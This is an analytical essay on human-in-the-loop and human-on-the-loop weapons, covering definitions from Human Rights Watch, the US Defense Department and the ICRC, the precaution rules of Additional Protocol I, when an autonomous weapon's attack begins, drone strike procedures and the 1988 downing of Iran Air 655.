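# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop weapons: human monitoring and compliance with the law of armed conflict

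## What it means for a person to be in or on the loop

A human-in-the-loop weapon carries out each attack only after a person approves it. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects and attacks targets itself, while a person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, only the human-on-the-loop weapon fires.

An operator may fail to act without having decided to. They may be looking at another screen or may not have understood the display in time, or jamming may have cut the data link that carries sensor data to them and commands back to the weapon. If the weapon needs approval to attack, any of these failures prevents the attack, which can itself be disastrous if the target was an incoming missile. If the operator can only veto an attack that would otherwise go ahead, the attack proceeds unless the weapon is also designed to cease fire when it loses contact.

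The difference matters for international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how armed conflicts are fought and allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. IHL puts its duties on people, and armed forces rely on a person in or on the loop as one means of meeting those duties. How much that person helps them comply depends on what he or she can see and change at each moment of an attack.

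### The targeting cycle

The loop is the sequence of steps that leads to an attack and then starts again. US joint targeting divides it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Someone or something notices a possible target, identifies and locates it, follows it, decides whether to attack it and with what, applies force, and then checks whether the target needs another attack. According to the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*, current efforts to speed up targeting with AI, including the US Project Maven and the Israeli system known as the Gospel, largely follow this model, although US Army brigades and divisions plan their fires by a different one.

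A machine can take over any of these steps without taking over the rest, so Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, want definitions to name the functions that a weapon performs on its own. They find a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified much less troubling than one that finds the target itself and hands the tracking to a person. The loop terms are less specific, and distinguish weapons by whether a person must approve an attack or the attack goes ahead unless a person stops it.

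| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find, identify, track | Person, machine or both | Machine, while a person watches | Machine |
| Decide | A person approves this attack | Machine, subject to a person's veto | Machine |
| Engage | Weapon fires after approval | Weapon fires unless a person stops it | Weapon fires |
| Assess | Person, machine or both | Person, machine or both | Machine, or people afterwards |

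Even with a human-out-of-the-loop weapon, people choose where to use it and against what kind of target, and someone activates it. Activation is the moment after which the weapon needs no further human action to select and attack a target. After activation, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop weapons can behave identically until someone tries to intervene. With a human in the loop, every engagement (the application of force to one selected target) requires human action before it can proceed.

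### Where the terms come from

Engineers worried about people and control loops long before the debate over autonomous weapons. A control loop is closed when something measures the effect of an action and uses the measurement to adjust the next one, as a thermostat does with a heater. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how an operator's control of a remote underwater vehicle changes with the degree of automation. Later writers on automation took a widely cited ten-level scale from their work.

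A few years later, nine specialists met for two days in Florida to work out how to study what they called supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) reported the result in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. In older manual control, person and machine together made up the loop, and an engineer could not analyse one without the other. In supervisory control, a computer closes the loop through its own sensors and effectors, while the person sets the initial conditions, monitors, and makes occasional adjustments. This is close to a human-on-the-loop weapon, though their examples were power plants, modern aircraft and command systems. They acknowledged that nobody had a good account of how best to share functions between people and computers, or of how errors arise between them, even though industry and government were adopting the technology.

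The three loop terms became prominent in the weapons debate through *Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The two organisations did not claim to have coined the terms, and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) says many other sources use them the same way. They define a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that needs a human command to select targets and deliver force, and their example is the armed drone of the time. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can intervene and end an engagement. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

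*Losing Humanity* also uses "fully autonomous weapon" to cover both human-out-of-the-loop weapons and human-on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that the person might as well be absent. Later users of the terms often omit this qualification. Under this definition, whether a human-on-the-loop weapon counts as fully autonomous depends on what the supervisor can actually do.

### How the American terms differ

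Two days after *Losing Humanity*, the US government published its own definitions in the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The directive that replaced it, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept most of them. A "semi-autonomous weapon system" is one that, once activated, should engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system" ("human-supervised" in 2012) lets operators intervene and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs. An "autonomous weapon system" can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the newer definition drops the word "human" before "operator", but the change does not seem to affect the meaning, since both editions define an operator as a person.

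The loop terms only partly match the categories in the American directive. In 2013 Human Rights Watch paired "in the loop" with "semi-autonomous", "on the loop" with "operator-supervised", and "out of the loop" with "autonomous", but noted that the last pair does not fit because the directive's "autonomous" weapons include supervised ones. The directive has no separate name for a weapon that nobody can stop, so an official who calls a weapon autonomous in the American sense has not said whether a person is watching it.

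"Semi-autonomous" does not correspond exactly to "in the loop", and this is probably the mismatch that matters most for legal purposes. The American definition requires an operator to select the target, but the target may be a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, though not every tank of a particular model. The weapon may then control the timing of its own shot. The category also includes homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, provided crews use tactics and procedures that make it likely that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a crew selects a formation of six tanks and launches such a missile, the seeker determines which tank is hit. If a seventh vehicle of similar shape has since driven into the area, the missile may be unable to distinguish it from the others and could hit it, even though the crew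 approved an attack only on the original formation.

The meaning of "select" therefore matters a great deal, and the Department of Defense has changed its definition. In 2012 it defined target selection as the determination that a target "is to be engaged", which sounds like a decision. The 2023 definition, the identification of a target "for engagement", sounds more like recognition. Yet the same glossary allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify potential targets by itself. A person stays in charge of such a weapon because the operator must also retain control over the decision to select targets for engagement.

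The vocabularies also classify weapons by different criteria. The American terms depend on what a weapon's designers intended, so an operator-supervised weapon keeps that label even when its operator is supervising eleven others. Human Rights Watch raised nearly the same case in 2013, when it asked whether one operator in charge of a dozen human-on-the-loop weapons could exercise the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that the directive demands. As *Losing Humanity* uses the terms, such limited supervision could make the same weapon fully autonomous. The directive also does not apply to mines or to munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, although the steered munitions are among the clearest examples of a human in the loop.

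### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that works to promote and strengthen IHL, uses a definition close to the American one. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, defines an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as a weapon that selects and applies force to one or more targets without human intervention. The paper explains that after a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure such things as heat, movement, shape or radar signals. The weapon strikes when the readings fit a target profile, a generalised pattern such as the infrared signature or the speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. The user cannot determine in advance what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

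A supervised weapon meets this definition because the definition depends on what triggers the force. A close-in weapon system, for example, is a rapid-firing gun that defends a ship against missiles. In automatic mode, it fires when something that fits the profile of a missile approaches. The operator can cancel the engagement but does not have to approve it first. The ICRC counts these guns as AWS, along with mines, some loitering munitions (which circle over an area before they strike) and the active protection systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at vehicles. It adds that operators supervise almost all AWS in real time and can intervene, which would make the human-on-the-loop weapon the ordinary form of AWS.

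"Without human intervention" could be misread to mean that nobody is able to intervene, in which case a supervised weapon would fall outside the category. The American definition rules out that reading by expressly including supervised weapons. In 2026, the expert group that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss AWS, settled on a definition of lethal AWS. Lundgren and Wood read it as largely matching the American one.

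Others define autonomous weapons differently. In 2013 Human Rights Watch classed the US Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome as "automatic" defences because they run through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting, and it left them out of the ban it sought. The British Ministry of Defence once reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and could therefore declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard require an AWS to be an artificial agent that can change its own internal states, but they allow it to operate with a person in, on or out of the loop, so even a weapon that waits for approval might be an AWS under their definition.

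Lundgren and Wood criticise such demanding definitions for excluding many of the weapons under debate. They also think the broad definition covers too much to be useful by itself, since it includes landmines, missile interceptors and, read literally, combat dogs. They would keep it as a base and add detail for each purpose, inserting "machine-based" to exclude dogs and "if properly functioning" so that a malfunctioning weapon is still regulated. The broad definition is the better starting point for asking whether human monitoring keeps attacks lawful, because it includes supervised weapons, and excluding them would mean assuming that supervision had already solved the problem.

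A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for people to decide on and applies no force itself, so it is not an AWS. The ICRC excludes such tools from the scope of its paper, along with weapons whose autonomy extends only to navigation or to locking on to a target that someone defined beforehand. If a commander reads the software's list and approves a strike, a human is in the loop, however much of the finding and identifying the software did. If engineers connect the list directly to a launcher, the software and launcher together become an AWS, even though the targeting code is unchanged. The classification depends on how the software's output leads to force, not on how much the commander relies on the software, so a commander who accepts every entry on the list is still formally in the loop.

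### Observing, understanding and intervening

People who say that a weapon operates "under human oversight" may mean that someone is watching it, understands what it is doing, or can stop it. Oversight can easily include one or two of these without the rest. An intelligence analyst with a video feed but no link to the weapon may see and understand everything without being able to affect the outcome. An operator with an abort button and a screen that shows only the word "engaging" can stop the weapon but has no basis for deciding whether to do so. Someone at the console of a defensive gun may see every object on the radar display without knowing why the software has ranked one of them as a threat.

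Watching a system does not reliably produce understanding of it, either. The FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, tells designers to give users an active role at every level of automation, because users cannot stay aware of a system's state passively. It warns that less active involvement may weaken a user's grasp of important information and slow the response to an emergency. The guidance does not deal with weapons, but a human-on-the-loop operator on a quiet day has much the same job of watching for long periods with little to do.

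It helps to use "monitoring" to mean only continuing observation, and "veto" to mean the power to stop the attack. A human-on-the-loop arrangement needs both, because without monitoring a person has no basis for deciding when to use the veto.

The person may observe the weapon, the target or the surroundings. The Department of Defense requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that gives feedback on system status, and that offers clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. These requirements correspond fairly well to understanding, observing and intervening, but the feedback they specify concerns the weapon. It could show an operator that the gun is loaded, in automatic mode and tracking object 14, without showing whether object 14 is a missile or an airliner, or whether a fishing boat lies in the line of fire. The legality of the attack depends heavily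 on these facts about the target and the surroundings. The weapon's own sensors may not supply them, because a sensor that measures everything the target profile calls for can still miss people standing nearby.

Approval and monitoring also differ in timing. A person approves an attack at one moment, based on what they know then, but monitors it over a period. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a parked rocket launcher, using a munition that takes four minutes to arrive, and two minutes into the flight a bus pulls up beside the launcher. The approval may have been sound when the officer gave it, but it did not take the bus into account. Only someone who is still watching the surroundings, and who can still divert or abort the munition, can protect the passengers. A human-in-the-loop weapon may have no such person, because the term means only that a person approves the attack. With a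 human-on-the-loop weapon, someone may watch throughout without ever having approved any particular attack. An armed force can also combine the two by requiring approval for each attack and keeping an observer who can abort it until the munition lands.

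## What the law requires before and during an attack

Someone who can abort a munition in flight has to know when the law requires them to do so. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It limits what a force may attack and obliges the people in charge to check their targets beforehand and call off an attack that proves unlawful.

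The encyclopaedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* reports that 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States, which makes the Phalanx gun, signed it in December 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, which makes Iron Dome, never signed. Customary law still binds both countries. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law. An ICRC casebook explains that the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist both in Protocol I and in customary law, and that the customary versions apply to civil wars as well as wars between states.

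*Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), part of the ICRC's study of customary law, covers the rules that matter most to a person monitoring a weapon. The study is not a treaty, and a government may accept a duty as customary without accepting the ICRC's wording of it.

| Duty | Protocol I | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives | Articles 48, 51(2), 52(1)–(2) | 1, 7–9 |
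| Spare civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities | Article 51(3) | 6 |
| Spare people who are surrendering, captured or incapacitated | Article 41 | 47 |
| Make no indiscriminate attack | Article 51(4), 51(5)(a) | 11–13 |
| Make no disproportionate attack | Articles 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14, 18 |
| Take constant care to spare civilians | Article 57(1) | 15 |
| Verify the target | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 |
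| Choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm | Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | Article 57(2)(b) | 19 |
| Warn civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | Article 57(2)(c) | 20 |

### What a force may attack

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Articles 51 and 52 apply this principle of distinction by forbidding attacks on civilians and civilian objects.

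Article 49 defines an "attack" as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles is therefore carrying out attacks, even if its crew use it only to protect themselves. But the Protocol leaves much of naval and air combat to other rules. Its provisions on civilians cover fighting that may affect people or objects on land, so they may not apply to a ship's gun firing over the open ocean.

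Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank normally qualifies by its nature. A hill may qualify because of where it is, a bridge because enemy troops are about to cross it, and a hotel because soldiers are sleeping there, though the hotel becomes a civilian object again once they move out.

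If there is doubt about whether a school or a house is contributing to military action, Article 52(3) of the Protocol requires attackers to presume that it is not. Article 50 likewise requires them to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian.

An attacker can also violate the principle of distinction without aiming at civilians. Under Article 51(4), an attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, or if it uses a weapon or tactic that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The rule applies to each use of a weapon, so a weapon that passes the legal review states conduct before fielding it can still be used in an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC gives the example of a commander who activates an AWS against enemy troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it.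 Activating the weapon without knowing which other objects might trigger it would be equally indiscriminate, and the ICRC likens this to firing blind.

Article 51(5) adds that an attacker may not bombard a town as if several separate military objectives in it were one. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) ask what this means for an AWS that can strike several targets on one mission. Governments have not settled whether the user must authorise each target or whether it is enough that all the targets belong to one larger, identifiable objective.

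Governments also disagree about how much evidence they need to identify a target. Some presume that any person or object in a defined area of heavy fighting, sometimes called a "kill box", is a lawful target. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac find no explicit ban on using location or similar indicators, but think relying on them alone arguably falls short of what the law requires. That seems right, since the Protocol presumes the opposite in cases of doubt.

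### How a target's status changes

A target's legal status can change while a munition is on its way, or while an autonomous weapon system waits for something to match its target profile.

The ICRC gives the example of a civilian truck that an army requisitions to take soldiers to the front. The truck is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. When its owner drives it home in the evening, it is a civilian object, even though its shape and engine heat are the same. The status of objects that are military by nature is much more stable. An AWS that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to mistake a merchant ship for one, and the submarine will probably still be a lawful target the next day.

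Civilians can also lose their protection and regain it. Under Article 51(3) they keep it "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The ICRC explains that a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell for his own profit is not taking a direct part, so nobody may attack him. If he steals them to help the other side, he is a lawful target, but only while he is participating, even though the theft would look the same on camera.

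Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This includes captured soldiers, soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, and soldiers too wounded or sick to defend themselves, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A soldier can gain this protection within seconds by putting down his rifle and raising his hands. The ICRC warns that an AWS might be unable to tell these movements from those of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Even states disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France regard it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate.

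Article 41 also protects a person who "should be recognized" as *hors de combat* in the circumstances, even if the attacker has not recognised this. An operator who misses an obvious surrender because he is watching another screen may have no defence. But the circumstances presumably include a poor camera image, so a surrender that is obvious to one operator might not be visible to another.

How long an approval remains valid depends on the target. It may last for days for a warship, until the soldiers get out for the truck, and only a moment for a person. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which someone could use an AWS against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Its reason is that the machine selects targets by a generalised profile. A supervisor could in principle correct the machine, but only if he noticed the soldier's raised hands in time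 and still had a way to stop the shot.

### What people must check beforehand

Article 57 sets out the precautions required in attack. Its first paragraph requires constant care to spare civilians during military operations, a term that covers more than attacks. The NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, in *Principle of precautions*, describes this as an obligation of conduct, meaning that compliance depends on the effort people make to reduce the risk to civilians. The obligation applies throughout the planning and execution of an operation and generally demands more as the danger to civilians increases. It does not specify particular steps, which are listed in the second paragraph.

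Under Article 57(2)(a), people who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. With a human-in-the-loop weapon, an officer can check the particular vehicle on the screen before approving the shot. The user of an AWS cannot do this at activation, because nobody yet knows which vehicle the weapon will strike. The user can instead verify that the target profile describes something lawful to attack, and that nothing else in the area is likely to fit it.

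The ICRC expects attackers to collect, analyse and use timely information from all reasonably available sources up to the launch and, to the extent feasible, during the attack. Attackers are judged on the information they could reasonably have had at the time, so a civilian death does not by itself prove that someone broke the rule. An officer who checked nothing has broken it even if the munition hits a tank.

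Protocol I does not define "feasible", but several of the protocols to the CCW do, and the ICRC uses the same definition. A precaution is feasible if it is "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A patrol under mortar fire with one pair of binoculars may have to decide whether to attack a building based on what it can see, while a headquarters with a drone overhead and an hour to spare can watch who goes in and out. Feasibility therefore depends partly on equipment, and a force that acquires better sensors may have to check more carefully for the sake of civilians than it did before.

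A commander could choose an autonomous weapon too fast for anyone to supervise and then argue that supervision was not feasible. The ICRC rejects this argument. In its view, the precautions to consider include those that would have been feasible with another weapon or method, and the commander may sometimes have to choose a slower weapon.

In a paper published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), a speaker argues that these duties fall on those who have both the authority and the practical ability to take precautions. Some states have declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given level, but the speaker sees no reason to read the Protocol that way. On this view, even a junior console operator must personally take precautions if he has an abort button and permission to use it. If his orders forbid him to abort without a superior's consent,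 much of the duty presumably falls on the superior, who may not be looking at the screen.

### When an attack has to stop

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a clear military objective, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule applies to what attackers could foresee when they decided, including indirect effects such as a hospital losing power after a strike on an electricity station. No formula converts deaths into military advantage, so someone has to make a judgement, and both the expected harm and the advantage can change after an attack has begun. More civilians may arrive, or the advantage may shrink, for instance if the enemy unit that depended on a bridge has already crossed it. A person monitoring an attack may therefore have to reassess proportionality even when the target's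 identity was never in doubt.

Under Article 57(2)(b), people must cancel or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or has special protection, or that they should now expect disproportionate harm to civilians. When the bus in the earlier example pulls up beside the rocket launcher, the launcher is still a military objective, so the attack does not automatically become unlawful. If the launcher is empty and the munition would kill thirty passengers, the observer should almost certainly divert it. If the launcher is about to fire on a crowded town, the answer is less obvious. The observer needs to know how to abort the attack, what the launcher is doing, and roughly how many people are on the bus.

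The treaty and the customary rule differ slightly. The treaty states that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended", while customary Rule 19 requires a party only to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend it. In many cases the difference may have little effect, because a munition such as an artillery shell cannot be recalled once fired. It could matter more for a munition that engineers could have equipped with an abort function but did not.

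The words "becomes apparent" make the duty depend on somebody's knowledge. States disagree about whether these rules require a force to keep a person watching, but an observer who sees that the target is a school bus and can stop the attack plainly must do so. The ICRC adds that instructions issued in advance cannot be sufficient precautions by themselves, since the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues afterwards.

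### When an attack by an autonomous weapon begins

The duties to verify a target apply before an attack, and the duty to cancel or suspend applies once the attack has begun. A soldier with a rifle fires moments after deciding to attack, but an AWS may search for an hour between activation and its first engagement. The Protocol does not specify when in that hour the attack begins.

The ICRC treats each occasion on which an autonomous weapon system (AWS) selects and engages a target as a separate attack, but holds that all of these attacks start when a person activates the weapon. One of its reasons is that people must make the legal assessments, and they can make them only before activation because the AWS then proceeds without them. The ICRC also points to the law on mines. An amended protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons applies several rules that usually govern attacks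 to the placing of a mine, long before anyone steps on it.

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint project of SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) also date the start of the attack to the weapon's activation, but for a different reason. They argue that from then on the weapon directly endangers every person and object in its area that fits the target profile, even if its sensors have not yet detected them. The idea of direct endangerment comes from a 1982 survey by an international society of military lawyers, whose members generally felt that a mine could amount to an attack as soon as it directly endangered someone.

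On the competing interpretation, the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a particular target. The United States has left room for a later starting point like this. In a 2019 working paper for the CCW talks, which Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac quote, it argued that the legal requirements concern "attacks" rather than the firing or activation of weapons as such. It reasoned that a single firing might be only part of an attack, and activation alone might not be an attack at all. This cautious wording does not establish that the United States dates every attack from the individual engagement.

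Both interpretations have problems. The ICRC's argument about human assessment is weaker for a supervised weapon than for one that nobody can contact, because a supervisor can keep making assessments after activation. Activation may also be too early a date for a munition that someone switches on at a distant base and that starts searching only when it reaches the battlefield, an exception that Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac acknowledge. The problem with the later date is that an act can be an attack even if it causes no harm, as with a shot that misses, so an attack may already have begun at activation even if there is no target yet. For a weapon that starts searching as soon as someone activates it, the ICRC's date seems more convincing, because no further human decision is needed between activation and the violence.

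#### Assessing every possible strike

If the attack begins at activation, the user must complete the legal assessment by then, even for targets that nobody has yet identified. The ICRC concludes that users must assess the lawfulness of all possible strikes in advance. The assessment must cover whoever or whatever might trigger the weapon, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. It must also allow for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes between activation and the strike.

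Suppose a commander wants to send a munition to search a valley for air-defence radars for forty minutes. She would need to know whether any civilian equipment there emits a similar signal. She would also need to consider whether the enemy might park a radar beside a clinic, and whether people are likely to be using the road past the radar then. She can probably answer these questions for an empty valley with one road, but almost certainly not for a city, where the possible strikes are too varied and conditions on the streets change too quickly. The ICRC accepts that such an assessment is possible only under strict limits on the weapon's surroundings and on the weapon itself, including the types of target it may attack.

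Even on the view that an attack begins only when the weapon engages a target, the user must still plan, take constant care and verify targets. If anything, this view makes verification harder to explain, because it has to hold good when the weapon selects a target, and with a human-on-the-loop weapon no person makes a decision at that moment. If the assessment made at activation is no longer valid by then, a supervisor has to update it. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac report that states mostly treat the timing of the assessment as a matter of context, and that it must be closer to the use of force when the environment is more changeable and civilians are more likely to be present.

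#### What each date means for calling an attack off

Suppose the commander activates the munition at 10:00. At 10:25 a column of refugees stops beside a radar, and the supervisor sees them on a video feed. The munition selects that radar at 10:31 and would hit it twenty seconds later.

If the attack began at 10:00, it is already under way when the refugees arrive. If a strike on the radar would now be disproportionate, the supervisor has a duty under Article 57(2)(b) to suspend the attack, and has six minutes to do it before the munition selects the radar. If the attack begins only at 10:31, there is no attack to cancel at 10:25. In that case, the duty to cancel or suspend applies for twenty seconds, and for a faster weapon it might apply for less time than a person needs to react.

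The supervisor should probably intervene at 10:25 on either interpretation, since the duty of constant care covers the whole operation. But constant care is a general standard, so a supervisor who hesitated could argue about how much care was enough. Article 57(2)(b) specifically requires cancelling or suspending the attack once the facts are apparent. If the attack begins at activation, the supervisor's veto therefore has a much clearer legal function, and the supervisor has longer to use it.

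When the attack ends also matters. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac suggest that it could end when the weapon is switched off or destroyed, runs out of ammunition or stops searching. If the supervisor pauses the munition until the refugees leave and then lets it continue, he has presumably suspended and resumed the same attack. If he gives it a new target profile during the pause, it may be a new attack, which would require new legal assessments. The two cases can be hard to tell apart in practice, and a supervisor in a hurry may not notice that he has started a new attack.

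Military advantage is also harder to judge when several strikes belong to one larger operation. Some states, including the United States, assess the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that serve a common and limited aim, such as a series of strikes on radars to bring down an air-defence system. Where the strikes have no such connection, the attacker has to judge the advantage of each separately. Either way, the value of later strikes can fall as earlier ones succeed. If the air-defence system has collapsed after the fourth radar, striking a fifth may no longer justify the risk to civilians that it once would have. A supervisor who looks only at the fifth radar will not know that the system has already collapsed.

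With a human-in-the-loop weapon, it matters much less when the attack is considered to begin. Someone approves a particular engagement, usually shortly before the weapon applies force, so verification comes before approval on either interpretation of when the attack begins. The duty to cancel or suspend the attack then applies during the munition's flight, though whether anyone can still do so depends on the weapon.

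## Human-in-the-loop weapons: a person approves each attack

A strike by a remotely piloted aircraft is the usual example of a human-in-the-loop attack. Procedures differ between armed forces and operations, but a typical American case is a strike by an MQ-9 Reaper, a drone that can circle for most of a day, on a target that nobody had planned in advance to attack.

### From detection to release

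Suppose the Reaper's camera shows two men lifting a rocket tube into a pickup truck outside a village. The pilot and the sensor operator, who controls the camera and the aiming laser, may be in a cabin thousands of kilometres away. The video, in colour by day and infrared at night, reaches them by satellite a second or two late. When the sensor operator zooms in far enough to make out the tube, the picture covers only a small patch of ground, and the crew lose sight of the lane behind the truck. An intelligence coordinator works with them and talks to analysts elsewhere, who watch the same video and can replay it.

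Several people contribute to identifying the target. The analysts may think the object is a rocket tube, troops nearby may report that someone has just fired at them, and an intercepted call may link the truck to an armed group. US forces call the result positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the target is lawful. That is well short of proof, and several of the reports may derive from the same mistaken report.

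A commander in an operations centre then decides whether to approve the strike. A military lawyer usually sits nearby and advises on whether the truck is a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Article 82 of Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. Which officer may approve the strike depends on the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when a force may shoot) and often on how many civilians the strike might kill. If the commander approves, a controller passes the clearance to the crew, and the pilot fires.

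Only the commander can approve the strike, but the pilot, the sensor operator and the controller can each stop it by refusing to go on, for example if a child climbs into the truck after the commander has approved. Minutes may pass between the approval and the shot, so the crew have to keep watching the truck.

For a planned strike on a fixed target such as a building, staff officers compile a file from satellite images and other intelligence, sometimes over months, and a commander approves the attack from that file. The missile may leave a ship while nobody has a live view of the building. A human is still in the loop, but the value of the approval depends much more on how recent the intelligence is than it does when someone is watching the target live.

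### What a person can still change after release

The Reaper's missile might take twenty-five seconds to reach the truck. Whether anyone can use that time depends on how the munition steers.

A fire-and-forget munition needs no input from the crew after launch. Many guided bombs use satellite navigation to reach coordinates that the crew entered before release, and some anti-tank missiles lock on to a vehicle's heat image before launch and then follow it on their own. If a bus pulls up beside a targeted truck after launch, the crew may see it but can do nothing about it. They have to take precautions before launch, such as checking the road for traffic or waiting until the truck has left a village.

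Other missiles carry a two-way data link. Some in the Israeli Spike family send pictures from a camera in the nose back to an operator, by fibre-optic cable or radio, and the operator can pick another aim point or fly the missile into open ground. Recent versions of the Tomahawk, a long-range American cruise missile, accept a new target by satellite in flight. The ability to redirect a missile is much less useful if nobody has a current view of the original target, because a person looking at an old photograph has no reason to redirect the missile. The link can also fail, and some drones then finish the attack by themselves.

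Most of the Hellfire missiles that Reaper drones carry steer towards laser light reflected from the target. The missile flies towards the target for as long as the sensor operator keeps the laser on it. The operator can abort the strike by moving the laser to empty ground, which a careful crew will have chosen before firing. Switching the laser off is worse, because the missile then lands somewhere nobody chose.

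Even this kind of abort is possible for only part of the flight. Suppose the missile flies for twenty-five seconds and can no longer turn far enough in the last five. If satellite delays take two seconds and the operator needs three to understand what has happened and react, the crew can save the passengers of a bus only if it appears in the first fifteen seconds. Dust or cloud can also break up the laser spot, and the missile still explodes somewhere even if the crew diverts it.

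A person can therefore keep overseeing an attack by a laser-guided missile, or one that sends back pictures, until the last few seconds, but can check an attack by a fire-and-forget munition only once, at or before release. For a Tomahawk, continued oversight depends on whether someone is watching the target.

Writers on autonomous weapons have proposed various standards for how far a person should be able to intervene, according to a survey by Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University cited in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. The mildest standards require that a person be able to cancel, suspend and modify attacks, while stricter ones require that intervention be possible "at any point in time". An ordinary satellite-guided bomb fails even the mildest standard once it has left the aircraft. A laser-guided Hellfire missile more or less meets the mildest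 standard but fails the stricter one, because a person can no longer intervene in its final seconds of flight.

### How approval supports distinction

An officer who approves a strike is approving an attack on a specific target, such as a truck, which someone has found and identified and the officer can therefore verify. The officer can also use information that is minutes or seconds old, which matters most for targets whose status changes quickly.

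The aircraft does not fire a missile if the analysts disagree, the video freezes or the commander does not answer. This fits the presumption that a person is a civilian when their status is in doubt.

These advantages depend on accurate information, enough time to consider it and an officer who is willing to refuse approval, so a force can lose all the advantages even if a person approves every attack.

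### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and missiles, could track many aircraft at once but could not identify their type. The missiles did not launch until the captain, Will Rogers, turned a firing key. The official account is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

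The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both airliners and military jets. The ship's computers had recorded the radar data and many of the crew's button presses on tape, so Fogarty could compare the recordings with what the crew remembered.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded about the aircraft | What the crew did or reported |
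|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet, over the Bandar Abbas runway | Began tracking it |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reported a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told its headquarters that it meant to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, still climbing | Rogers decided not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute or early in the next, an operator began reporting a descent |
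| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, above 12,000 feet | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile left the ship |

Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, 21 seconds after launch. They homed on radar energy that the ship directed at the target, so the crew may have had some ability to make them miss while they were in flight, but the crew had no reason to try.

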